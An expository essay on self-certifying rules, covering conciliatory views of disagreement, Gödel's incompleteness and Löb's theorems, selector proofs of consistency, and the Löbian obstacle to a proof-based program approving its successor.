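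She can still think that somebody else could do better. Suppose an outsider is about to visit the project. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the visit will leave him with a credence of 0.9 and a 0.4 probability that it will leave him with a credence of 0.4, and she would agree with him in either case. His expected penalty is then 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15, which is less than her 0.21. So she can think that 0.7 is the best number she can report today and also that his number will probably be better, because he will know more.

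### A test for meaning

Some rules fail their own tests, as when a committee votes by majority to abolish majority voting. The best-known case in philosophy is the verification principle, which says that only testable statements are meaningful but can't itself be tested. The logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, used it against metaphysics and theology. The version that A. J. Ayer made famous in English also counts statements that are true or false by definition, such as those of mathematics, as meaningful, but the principle doesn't seem to be true by definition either.

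Ayer later said that he meant the verification principle as a definition, though not an arbitrary one. Carnap came to treat such principles as proposals about what language to use in science. A proposal is neither true nor false, so the principle doesn't apply to it. But a theologian can decline a proposal, and the positivists had set out to show that her sentences were nonsense. They could still argue that scientific language is more useful, though she could ask for what purpose.

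The principle had another problem besides self-defeat. In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that Ayer's revised wording was far too permissive. Given three independent observation statements, for any statement, either it or its negation counted as verifiable. This objection doesn't involve applying the principle to itself, and calling the principle a proposal doesn't answer it.

### Disagreeing about disagreement

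Unlike the verification principle, which fails its own test whatever anybody thinks of it, some rules reject themselves only when other people object to them. You may remember that the piano in your childhood home stood in the living room, while your sister remembers it in the den. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, learning this gives you a good reason to doubt your memory, since you know she is intelligent. Conciliatory views turn this into a general rule. If someone whose judgement you respect reaches a different conclusion from the same evidence, you should move at least a little towards that conclusion. But many able philosophers reject conciliatory views, so someone who holds one and respects its critics should become less confident of it.

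Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, considers two ways of turning this into an objection. In one, you think it will rain tomorrow and a stubborn friend thinks it won't. You move toward his view, he doesn't move toward yours, and you still disagree. If you move again each time you find that he still disagrees, you will end up adopting his view just because he is stubborn. In the published version, a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement* (2010), Elga rejects this objection because you knew after the first round that your friend would repeat himself, so you learn nothing new from the later rounds. A further opinion should move you only to the extent that it is independent of those you have already counted.

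He thinks the other objection succeeds. Your view about disagreement is part of your inductive method, and that method covers every topic, including which method to use. Elga imagines two methods, M and N:

1. If you see lightning and then a rainbow, M recommends belief state X.
2. If you see lightning and then a rainbow, N recommends belief state Y, and nobody can be in both states at once.
3. If you see lightning, M recommends that you stop following M and follow N.

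Suppose you follow a method, M, and see lightning and then a rainbow. M recommends X directly, but it also recommends a rival method, N, which recommends Y. You can't take both pieces of advice. Lewis argued that we can't go on trusting a method that prefers a rival. Elga argues that M's advice is incoherent even if the lightning never comes. Since conciliatory views recommend against themselves whenever enough respected people reject them, he concludes that they "stand refuted".

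A defender might reply that a conciliatory view only asks you to become less sure of the view itself, not to switch to another. Elga answers that if you are less sure how to respond to disagreement, you should respond differently to the next disagreement. Even a small change can amount to following a competing method.

Elga finds two kinds of view that don't reject themselves. One kind never requires you to change your opinion in response to disagreement if you judged the evidence correctly, so disagreement about the view itself doesn't undermine it. The other kind, which he favours, requires you to revise your opinions about the weather, politics and almost everything else when others disagree, but not your opinion about how to respond to disagreement.

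This exemption looks like special pleading, since the right response to disagreement is a difficult and controversial topic and seems an odd place to stop listening to other people. Elga answers by imagining that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row, and that a reader complains that the editors are rigorous about toasters but go easy on themselves. The editors can reply that recommending a toaster means presenting that recommendation as a good one, so they can't also say that a magazine with contrary recommendations is better. Elga thinks the same holds for any fundamental rule, by which he means one that no other rule governs or evaluates. To be consistent, such a rule has to be dogmatic about its own correctness.

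This is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because the exemption follows from a requirement on all fundamental rules. For the same reason, the exemption gives us no help in choosing which rule to adopt. A rule of always deferring to a crystal ball could include the same exemption. Similarly, if the editors must rank their own magazine first to be consistent, that ranking gives readers no evidence that the magazine's toaster ratings are reliable.

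### Christensen's replies

David Christensen, who defends conciliatory views, thinks that Elga's argument needs an unstated premise. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, imagines that he would be 0.9 confident of some philosophical theory on the arguments alone, but conciliation lowers his confidence to 0.52. He then learns that many experts reject conciliation, and loses confidence in conciliation too. According to Elga's argument, he should now give less weight to disagreement and raise his confidence in the theory above 0.52, which conciliation forbids. But conciliation doesn't require him to raise it. He could follow conciliation completely by doubting it and staying at 0.52. The conflict arises only if we add that people's beliefs should fit their opinions about which beliefs are rational. Christensen calls this a level-connecting principle.

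Conciliationists can't easily do without a principle like this, as he admits. They adjust their views when other people disagree because disagreement suggests they have misjudged the evidence. If suspecting a misjudgement gave them no reason to change their minds, they would have no reason to conciliate.

The details of the principle matter, though. Suppose that Connie is certain of conciliation and Steadman is equally certain that people should keep their opinions when others disagree. After talking to him, she lowers her credence in conciliation to 0.5. She now gives equal weight to the two views' recommendations, 0.5 and 1, and averages them to get 0.75. Averaging again with the new weights gives about 0.62. Matt Weiner pointed out that her credence c is stable when c = 0.5c + 1(1 − c), which gives c = 2/3.

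Christensen objects to this answer even though it is stable. The more probable Connie thinks conciliation is, the more weight she gives to the lower number, and so the less confident of it she is supposed to be. He takes this as a reason to distrust the averaging principle. Elga's argument relies only on the weaker idea that if you doubt a rule, it should have less influence on your other beliefs.

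Christensen also thinks the argument proves too much. Suppose you have thought about a complex question for ten minutes and then learn that many people, most of them cleverer than you, have thought about it at length and all independently reached the opposite answer. Surely you should become less confident. But a similar group could just as unanimously reject the rule that you should, and then Elga's argument would refute that rule as well. The same goes for the rule that you should become less confident of an opinion when you learn that someone brainwashed you into holding it. If the argument counts against rules as plausible as these, it probably contains a mistake.

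He thinks the self-exemption has a problem that the magazine story obscures. A philosopher reaches Elga's view by the same kind of long, fallible reasoning she uses on every other topic. If people she considers better philosophers reject the view and she stays certain of it, she must think either that she is unusually reliable on this one subject or that she was lucky this time. She has no good reason to believe either. She could say that the arguments do support her, but anyone who has judged the evidence correctly could say that in any disagreement, and conciliationists reject it as begging the question. Elga can reply that consistency requires her to be certain, but even if it does, her reasoning is just as fallible.

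Christensen himself proposes that rationality involves ideals that sometimes conflict. One is to respect evidence of our own mistakes, and another is to keep our beliefs in line with our opinions about what the evidence supports. Usually we can do both. If a doctor makes a confident diagnosis and then realises that she has barely slept and is under the influence of powerful drugs, she should become less confident, which satisfies both ideals. But when the evidence of error concerns the ideals themselves, we may have to violate one of them whatever we believe. This view allows doubt about even the most fundamental rules, but it gives up a tidy theory. For example, if an expert wrongly tells you that a truth of logic is not one, the most rational response may be to become less certain of it, even though the laws of probability require certainty about logical truths.

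Christensen has since become more willing to give up the premise he found in Elga's argument. In *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, he argues that there are good reasons to doubt principles that forbid epistemic akrasia. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, define this as believing something while believing that it is rationally forbidden to believe it, or not believing something while believing that it is forbidden not to. Without those principles, Christensen argues, modest views don't undermine themselves. In *Epistemic Akrasia*, he adds that akratic beliefs are sometimes rational and that holding them is not a defect in itself. Littlejohn (2020) reaches a similar position from the conciliatory side, suggesting that if the conciliatory view is right, it might be right to keep conciliating however objectionable this seems to ourselves and to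 others.

This removes the contradiction, but it leaves people following a rule they no longer believe in. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he is much less confident of conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it. He also suspected that he was still "a bit more confident" than the view allows.

Some philosophers defend akratic believers by arguing that they can reasonably expect their own beliefs to be more accurate than the rational alternatives. In later work Christensen argues that this defence cannot succeed in general, though he thinks akrasia can be rational without it. The squared penalty is not enough to support the defence. Under that penalty, someone whose credence is 0.52 will always expect 0.52 to do better than a particular alternative such as 0.6 or 0.9. But if she doesn't know what the rational credence is, she may expect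 it to be more accurate than her own, just as the committee member expected the outsider's number to beat 0.7.

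## What Gödel's theorems show about self-certification

Elga and Christensen were arguing about rules that nobody has written out in full, so it is hard to settle what those rules imply about themselves. Logicians can prove what some sets of rules establish about themselves, because they state those rules in full. The most famous results of this kind are the two incompleteness theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

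### Formal systems

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs we can check mechanically. A proof is a finite list of statements in an exactly specified language, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A system can have infinitely many axioms, as long as a computer program could tell whether any given statement is one of them. Logicians say that a system proves a statement if some proof ends with that statement, even if nobody has written the proof down.

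The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which concerns the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The set theory ZFC is a much stronger system and is enough for all ordinary mathematics.

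A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either that statement or its negation. A sound system must be consistent, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound, because it can prove a false statement without also proving its negation.

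### Turning proofs into numbers

PA's axioms are about numbers, but Gödel showed how statements in its language could also be about PA. He gave every formula and every list of formulas a code number, much as a computer stores text as a string of digits. Checking whether x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y is then a calculation with two numbers, and the language of arithmetic can express any such calculation. For any formal system T, we can therefore write an arithmetical formula meaning "T proves the formula with code y", which is true exactly when some number x passes this check.

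The sentence Con(T) states that no number is the code of a proof in T of 0 = 1. It is a statement about numbers, but it is true exactly when T is consistent, so we can ask whether T proves it.

Gödel also constructed a sentence G that is provably equivalent, in T, to the statement that T does not prove G. People often say that G asserts its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns that this suggests too much, since the construction guarantees only that the two statements have the same truth value, not the same meaning. Having the same truth value is enough for the theorems.

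The first incompleteness theorem has three conditions:

- A program could recognise T's axioms.
- T contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Seven axioms about the next number, addition and multiplication, known as Robinson arithmetic, are enough, and it also counts if we can translate them into T's language.
- T is consistent.

If T meets these conditions, there is a sentence G in its language that T neither proves nor refutes. T proves that G is equivalent to the denial of "T proves G". Suppose T proved G. We could then write down the proof, work out its code and check it. T proves every correct calculation of this kind, so it would also prove "T proves G". But because of the equivalence, it would prove the denial of "T proves G" too, and so it would be inconsistent. To show that T doesn't refute G either, Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed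 the extra assumption by using a different sentence.

The theorem shows that a truth can be unprovable in a particular system, not that it is unprovable in every system. We can always add G to T as a new axiom, and the enlarged system proves it in one line, though it will have an unprovable sentence of its own. The theorem also doesn't apply to every system that mathematicians care about. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, and Alfred Tarski showed that elementary Euclidean geometry is too.

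### From the first theorem to the second

The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system of this kind does not prove Con(T). It needs a little more arithmetic than the first theorem, and PA has more than enough. It also needs a standard way of expressing "T proves". If we write □A for "T proves A", the standard is usually these three derivability conditions, which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced in 1939 and Martin Löb later simplified:

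- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **D2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because T can reproduce the check of any actual proof. D2 holds because we can join a proof of "if A, then B" to a proof of A and add B as the last line. To prove D3, we carry out the argument for D1 inside T. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, this takes about a dozen tedious pages for PA.

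The chapter derives the theorem as follows, with ⊥ standing for 0 = 1, so that Con(T) is ¬□⊥. T proves each of these lines:

1. G ↔ ¬□G, by the construction of G.
2. G → (□G → ⊥), from line 1 by logic.
3. □(G → (□G → ⊥)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □G → □(□G → ⊥), from line 3 by D2.
5. □G → (□□G → □⊥), from line 4 by D2.
6. □G → □□G, by D3.
7. □G → □⊥, from lines 5 and 6.
8. ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, from line 7.

Line 8 means that if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. This is half of the first theorem, and we now have a proof of it in T itself. Suppose that T also proves its own consistency. Then it proves four more lines:

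9. ¬□⊥, by supposition.
10. ¬□G, from lines 8 and 9.
11. G, from lines 1 and 10.
12. □G, from line 11 by D1.

Lines 10 and 12 contradict each other. So if T proves Con(T), T is inconsistent.

The derivability conditions matter because there are other ways to define "proves". *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives a deliberately crude example, in which "proves*" means "proves, and the statement is not 0 = 1". T easily proves that it doesn't prove* 0 = 1, because the definition rules this out. Similarly, a grants committee could define "complaint" to exclude complaints about its rubric, and then report that there were none. Rosser used a subtler definition, which counts a proof only if no proof with a smaller code proves the opposite. If T is consistent, this definition picks out exactly the same theorems as the usual one, but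 T can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. The second theorem therefore depends on how we express consistency, not just on which statements T proves.

### Why a system can't state its own soundness

Soundness is harder to express than consistency, because it involves truth. No formula in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences. If one did, the method that gave us G would give us a sentence L that is true if and only if it is not true, which is the liar paradox. This is Tarski's theorem, though Gödel found it first, in 1930, while trying to prove that a stronger system was consistent. Incompleteness follows quickly. We can define the provable sentences in arithmetic but not the true ones, so the two sets differ, and if T proves only truths, it must miss some. Tarski's theorem also means that no single sentence in T's language states that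 everything T proves is true. We can only write "if T proves A, then A" separately for each sentence A, and Löb showed that T proves this only when it also proves A.

### What the proof would have been worth

Even if PA could prove its own consistency, the proof wouldn't reassure anybody who doubted PA, because in standard logic an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. If it proves both A and not-A, then from A it proves "A or B", whatever B is, and from that and not-A it proves B.

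The committee's self-check passed 95% of good rubrics and 90% of bad ones. A comparable test for formal systems is whether they prove their own consistency. Every inconsistent system passes this test, and by the second theorem, every consistent system that meets the theorem's conditions fails. A proof of Con(PA) in PA would therefore show that PA is inconsistent. If we knew that no such proof existed, we would know that PA was consistent, but we can't learn this by searching, because there are infinitely many proofs to check.

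A consistent system can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. Suppose that PA is consistent, and add to it the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The new system is unsound, because this axiom is false, but it is still consistent, because PA can't refute the axiom. The new system proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that it is inconsistent itself, since it contains PA.

The second theorem mattered to mathematicians mainly because of what it implies about proving one system's consistency in another. In the 1920s Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of all of mathematics using only a small and uncontroversial part of it. Such a proof would have reassured people who trusted the small part but doubted the rest. But ZFC proves everything that PA proves, once we translate between their languages. So if ZFC can't prove Con(ZFC), neither can PA or any weaker system. In 1931, however,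 Gödel allowed that the formal system he had studied might not be able to express some proofs of the kind Hilbert wanted.

### Proving consistency from outside

Mathematicians often prove that one system is consistent if another is. In the nineteenth century they did this for non-Euclidean geometry by interpreting its terms within Euclidean geometry, so that any contradiction in the new geometry would translate into a contradiction in the old one. This is called a relative consistency proof, and it justifies confidence in the first system only as far as we can trust the second.

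Gerhard Gentzen gave the most famous proof of this kind in 1936, for PA. He used ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1 and eventually by ω², ω^ω and larger ordinals. ε₀ is the first ordinal after all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gentzen's method assigns an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA. He showed how to convert any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which cannot exist.

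Apart from induction up to ε₀, Gentzen's consistency proof for PA uses only very elementary arithmetic. By the second theorem, then, PA can't prove induction up to ε₀, though it can prove induction up to each smaller ordinal. Gentzen's system uses induction along a longer sequence than PA does but applies it only to simple properties, while PA applies ordinary induction to properties of any complexity, so his system isn't simply a stronger version of PA. Someone who distrusts induction on complicated properties but finds induction up to ε₀ clear has therefore learned something from his proof. To prove that elementary arithmetic with induction up to ε₀ is itself consistent, she will need yet another system.

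We could add Con(ZFC) to ZFC as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that ZFC is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency, so we need another axiom for that, and so on. If ZFC is sound, so is every system in the sequence. But this won't help someone who doubts ZFC, because if ZFC is inconsistent, so are all the others. Gödel said in 1951 that nobody can consistently claim both to see that a particular set of axioms is correct and to believe that it contains all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that the axioms are consistent, which is a mathematical truth that the axioms don't prove.

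Most mathematicians have little doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since its axioms seem plainly true of the ordinary numbers. The second theorem gives them no reason to change their minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the theorem concerns what can be derived in a particular system, and mathematicians can often prove that system's consistency by other means they accept.

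### Weaker systems that assert their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem does not apply to some systems because they do not meet one of its conditions. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Dan Willard (2011) calls a system self-justifying if it has a theorem stating that it is consistent and it is in fact consistent. We can give any system such a theorem by adding an axiom stating that 0 = 1 cannot be derived from the old axioms together with this one. But the new axiom usually makes the system inconsistent, because it allows the kind of derivation that Gödel discovered.

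Willard avoids this by weakening the arithmetic. His main systems can state that 12 is the product of 3 and 4, but they have no axiom stating that every two numbers have a product. Some assume that every two numbers have a sum, and these can prove only that they are consistent under a restricted method of proof that doesn't allow free use of earlier theorems. Others can prove that they are consistent under ordinary methods of proof, but they don't even assume that every number has a next number.

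There isn't much room to improve on this. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák and others, showed that a system can't prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it assumes that every number has a next number and that addition and multiplication obey their usual laws. Willard's systems are still useful, since many of them can prove translated versions of all PA's theorems stating that every number passes some mechanical check.

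Willard's axiom doesn't give us a reason to believe his systems are consistent. Adding the same kind of axiom to most systems produces an inconsistent system that also has an axiom stating its own consistency. We know Willard's systems are consistent because he proved it with ordinary mathematics that goes beyond them. He compares the axiom to an instinctive faith in one's own consistency, which he calls "less than a full-scale proof".

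### One candidate proof at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov claims in *The Provability of Consistency* (2020) that PA can prove its own consistency if we don't insist on proving Con(PA). Con(PA) is a statement about all numbers, and PA's axioms have unintended interpretations that include infinite "numbers" after the ordinary ones. In some of these interpretations, an infinite number counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Real proofs are finite, so Artemov thinks Con(PA) is stronger than a statement of consistency needs to be.

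Instead, he considers each number separately. For every n, PA proves that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, assuming that PA is consistent. That alone isn't very interesting, because each case is just a calculation. So Artemov asks for a selector proof, which has two parts:

- a single procedure that, for every number n, produces a proof in PA that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1;
- a proof in PA that the procedure always does this.

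His own procedure takes a candidate proof and works out how complex its formulas are. PA can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. The procedure uses the definition for that level to show that each line of the candidate is true, starting with the axioms. Since 0 = 1 is false, it can't be one of the lines.

Artemov is right that this doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem. But while the unintended interpretations explain why PA can't prove Con(PA), they don't show that Con(PA) is the wrong way to state PA's consistency. Con(PA), read as a statement about the ordinary numbers, is true exactly when PA is consistent.

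Grobner shows that selector proofs exist for a very wide range of systems, which he describes as a soft version of a result that Pudlák published in 1986. Given a number x, his procedure first checks whether x is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. There are two cases:

1. If x is not the code of such a proof, the procedure turns the check into a formal proof of this fact.
2. If x is the code of such a proof, the procedure takes that proof and extends it. Everything follows from 0 = 1, including the statement that x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1.

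Either way, the procedure returns a valid proof in T of the statement we asked for, and T proves that it always does.

This doesn't require T to be consistent. Suppose T is PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1. The axiom is a one-line proof of 0 = 1, with some code k. Given k, the procedure returns a proof that k is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1. The statement is false, but the proof obeys all the rules of T. Inconsistent systems therefore have selector proofs just as consistent ones do, so the existence of a selector proof is no evidence of consistency. Grobner uses his result to distinguish between having one procedure that proves every case and proving one sentence that covers them all, and he doesn't present it as a challenge to Gödel.

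Richard Kimberly Heck, a philosopher at Brown University, had made a similar objection in 2019. Heck defined a system as "Artemov consistent" if, for every n, it proves that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1. A fairly weak part of PA proves that every system containing Robinson arithmetic is consistent in this sense, including PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Heck compared this with Rosser's definition, under which many inconsistent systems also count as consistent. Artemov replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that this was a misunderstanding, because he had discussed that notion only to contrast it with his actual proposal.

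In his 2020 paper, Artemov describes a procedure just like Grobner's and rejects it. He accepts that it gives a selector proof, but denies that this proves consistency, because if n did contain a contradiction, the procedure would still produce "a fake proof" that it didn't. He thinks his own procedure is better because it explains why no candidate can contain a contradiction. He admits there is no formal criterion for telling the two kinds of procedure apart, and points out that logicians also rely on judgement when they reject Rosser's definition.

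*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) proves that a system T has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". This conditional is trivial when W is T itself, so the mere existence of a selector proof tells us little. The result also limits Artemov's method, because PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA with Con(PA) added. Gadsby takes no side on whether Artemov has shown that PA proves its own consistency.

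In his latest defence, *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) argues that Gödel's theorem rules out only what he calls compact proofs of consistency. A selector proof is compact if all the individual proofs it produces use axioms from one finite part of PA. His own is not, because it needs more and more induction axioms as the candidates get more complicated. This account of what the theorem excludes is precise, but it doesn't make his proof more reassuring. The proof uses induction for properties of every complexity, which is what someone who doubts PA is likely to doubt. Artemov accepts that a proof in PA couldn't by itself show that PA is consistent, so he relies on the informal argument to convince us, but anyone it convinces already trusts the reasoning that PA formalises.

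### "No institution can assess itself"

In his 2005 book on the use and abuse of Gödel's theorem, Franzén suggests that no other mathematical theorem has aroused so much interest among non-mathematicians. He explains that people often misapply it because "system", "consistent" and "complete" have everyday as well as technical meanings. He also stresses that the theorem shows a system to be incomplete only in its arithmetic, and does not show whether the system can settle other questions.

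A well-known misuse of the theorems is J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that minds can't be machines. Lucas argued that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, we can see that its sentence G is true, although the machine can't prove it. But we know only that if the machine is consistent, G is true, and the machine can prove that too, as line 8 of the derivation shows. To know more than the machine does, we would have to be able to see whether any given machine is consistent, and there is little reason to think we can.

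People also say that Gödel proved that no institution can assess itself. Spelled out, the argument might go like this:

1. An institution's rules form a formal system.
2. The system contains enough arithmetic.
3. It is consistent.
4. To assess itself, the institution would have to prove the system's consistency from its own rules.
5. No consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

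The fifth premise is true if we add the technical conditions, but the other four all fail for the grants committee.

The committee's rubric is not a formal system. If one member gives a proposal 4 for originality and another gives it 2, no program could tell us which score follows from the rubric. The same problem arises for law. Rogers and Molzon argued in the *Michigan Law Review* in 1992 that legal theorists should get used to the incompleteness of legal systems, provided that the analogy between law and axiomatic systems is "tight enough". That condition is hard to meet, since judges disagree about what follows from a statute. We can explain gaps in the law without Gödel. A law about horses may not mention cars, for example, and the legislature can fix this by adding a clause. Gödel's theorem concerns incompleteness that we can't remove by adding axioms, so long as a program could recognise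 the axioms.

The rubric also contains too little arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply. The members add four scores and rank the totals, which never exceed 20. If the foundation wrote the axioms of PA into its bylaws, the bylaws would become incomplete, but the unprovable sentences that Gödel's method produces would be about numbers rather than grants.

Institutions often have conflicting rules, and Gödel's theorems don't describe how people cope with them. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, but a committee with two incompatible deadlines doesn't conclude that it must fund every proposal. Its members ignore one of the deadlines or ask somebody which is right.

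The fourth premise is wrong about what the trustee wanted to know. She asked whether the rubric rewards the right things, and a consistent rubric could still reward the wrong ones, such as long titles. The members can look at what past projects achieved, which doesn't involve deriving anything from axioms. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the same point about science in his notebook *Gödel's Theorem*, where he says deduction from axioms is far from our only source of knowledge.

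The committee can sometimes determine even whether its own rules are consistent. Suppose it has a rule to fund every proposal that scores at least 15 and another to reject every proposal that scores 0 for feasibility. With four criteria, each scored from 0 to 5, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible score sheets, and the committee can check them all in a spreadsheet. The only conflict is a proposal that scores 0 for feasibility and 5 on everything else. Its total is 15, so the committee must both fund and reject it. If the members raise the funding threshold to 16 and check again, they will find no conflict. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorems, because there are only finitely many cases to check.

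Even for formal systems, the conclusion is too strong, because the theorem doesn't rule out a system's users finding its faults. A program that lists all of T's proofs will eventually print a contradiction if T is inconsistent, but if T is consistent, the program will run forever without confirming it. The theorem doesn't give outside assessors an advantage either, since no system weaker than T can prove that T is consistent.

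Two points still hold by analogy. A committee's approval of its own rubric is little evidence that the rubric is good if the committee would have approved a bad one too, and a certificate from another body helps only if that body is reliable. But Thomas Reid's remark about the dishonest man already covers the first point, and Sextus Empiricus made the second many centuries before Gödel. The analogy is also imperfect, because a proof of Con(PA) in PA would show that PA is inconsistent, whereas the committee's approval is still very weak evidence that its rubric is good.

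## Why a reasoner cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy

Löb showed that, for any statement A, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves A, then A is true" only when it also proves A. So even someone who cares about a single statement A, and doesn't need a proof that the whole system is consistent, gains nothing from a PA proof of this conditional, because she could use the proof of A instead.

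### Löb's theorem

Löb published this result in 1955. It holds for any formal system T that meets the conditions of the second incompleteness theorem. With □A again standing for "T proves A", the theorem is:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

It follows from the second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □A → A, and let T′ be T with ¬A added as an axiom.

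1. T′ proves ¬□A, because it contains ¬A and proves that □A would imply A.
2. Any contradiction in T′ would give us a proof of A in T, since we could assume ¬A, reach the contradiction and conclude A. So if T doesn't prove A, T′ is consistent.
3. T′ is strong enough to prove what step 2 states. With step 1, this means that T′ proves its own consistency.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, T′ is inconsistent.
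5. By step 2, T proves A.

If A is 0 = 1, then □A → A is equivalent to Con(T), so the second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's. The same holds for any false calculation, so a consistent T can't prove that if it proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5.

This is no reason to doubt T's proofs. If T is sound, □A → A is true for every A, but T can prove it only when T can already prove A without it.

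### A program that acts only on proof

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a practical version of the problem in a draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of advanced AI. Suppose a foundation has a program that releases a payment only after proving, in T, that the payment is permitted. Someone writes a faster replacement with the same axioms and the same proof requirement. The old program must decide whether to hand over to the replacement, and it will do so only if it has a proof to justify the decision.

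The old program can read the new one's code and prove that it will release a payment only if T proves that the payment is permitted. To approve the replacement, the old program needs to prove that the new one will release only permitted payments. The missing step is □A → A, where A is the statement that a given payment is permitted and □A is the statement that T proves A. By Löb's theorem, T proves this step only for payments that it already proves are permitted. The old program could check every future payment itself, but that would make the replacement pointless.

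This difficulty became known as the Löbian obstacle. The old program can't approve the new one by this method, even though it can prove that the two differ only in speed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff insisted that any solution should let an agent trust a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do, a requirement they called the Vingean principle.

### Weaver's four cases

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine M that reasons in a formal system T and may perform a certain action once it has proved A. He describes four situations in which M seems entitled to act but can't. Changing M's instructions so that a proof of □A (the statement that A is provable in T) also permits the action solves the problem in only two of the four.

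| Kind of trust | What M has proved | What M needs | Does accepting □A help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | An assistant has found a proof of A | A | Yes |
| Reflective | A proof of A exists, but it is too long to write out | A | Yes |
| Reflectively coherent | For every n, T proves A(n) | For every n, A(n) | No |
| Disjunctive | Either A is true or T proves A | A | No |

In the naturalistic case, M has built an assistant to prove theorems in T, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M can conclude that T proves A, but not that A is true. To conclude that A is true, M has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows that every line will pass. In the reflective case, M has no assistant, but it has a short argument that T proves A and an algorithm that would write out the proof. Running the algorithm might take longer than anyone could wait. In both cases M has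 a proof of □A, so the new instructions let it act.

The reflectively coherent case concerns general statements. M might be able to check, for each n, that the first n digits of π don't contain a hundred 9s in a row, and still have no proof that this holds for every n. If M also proves that T proves every instance, and T is sound, then every instance is true. M still can't act, because it has proved neither the general statement nor that T proves it.

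Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether we could design T so that it always took this last step, inferring a general statement after proving that it proves every instance. Weaver shows that no consistent system containing PA can do this. Let A(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. By the same two-case argument that gives Grobner's selector proofs, T proves that it proves A(n) for every n. If T could then infer that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

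The disjunctive case can also arise from T's own consistency. An inconsistent system proves everything, so T proves the statement "either T is consistent or T proves that T is consistent." If T is sound, it proves neither half. If M is allowed to act when T is consistent, either half would permit the action, but M can't establish either one.

Weaver also considers letting M ignore the words "T proves" wherever they appear, but rejects the idea because it can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent. Removing both instances of "PA proves" leaves the claim that if PA is consistent, then it is inconsistent.

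### Weaker successors

A program can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T₁ be T plus an axiom for each statement A that if T proves A, then A is true. Let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₁₀₀ can hand over to one that uses T₉₉, which can hand over to one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred handovers, the current program uses T and can't approve a successor that also uses T.

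We could start with a system that includes all of T₁, T₂, T₃, .... But its successor has to use one of them, perhaps T₁₀₀₀, and then only a finite number of handovers remain. Starting further along the ordinals doesn't avoid this, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends, a fact that Gentzen's consistency proof also uses. Each program can also prove less than the one before it, even though the handovers are meant to improve the program.

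Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a sequence of systems U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on that avoids this decline, with each system trusting the next. Unconditional trust would make the systems inconsistent, because U₀ could turn any of its own proofs into a proof in U₁ by raising every subscript by one, so trusting U₁ would mean trusting itself. Uₙ therefore trusts Uₙ₊₁ provided that n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, this condition holds for every n, and U₀ can verify it for any particular n, so the handovers can continue forever.

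U₀ can also prove that if the condition held for every n, U₀ would be inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, it then proves that the condition fails for some n, which would mean that ZFC is inconsistent. So every program in the line can approve its successor, but they all accept a statement that almost every mathematician believes is false.

### Assertible but not thereby true

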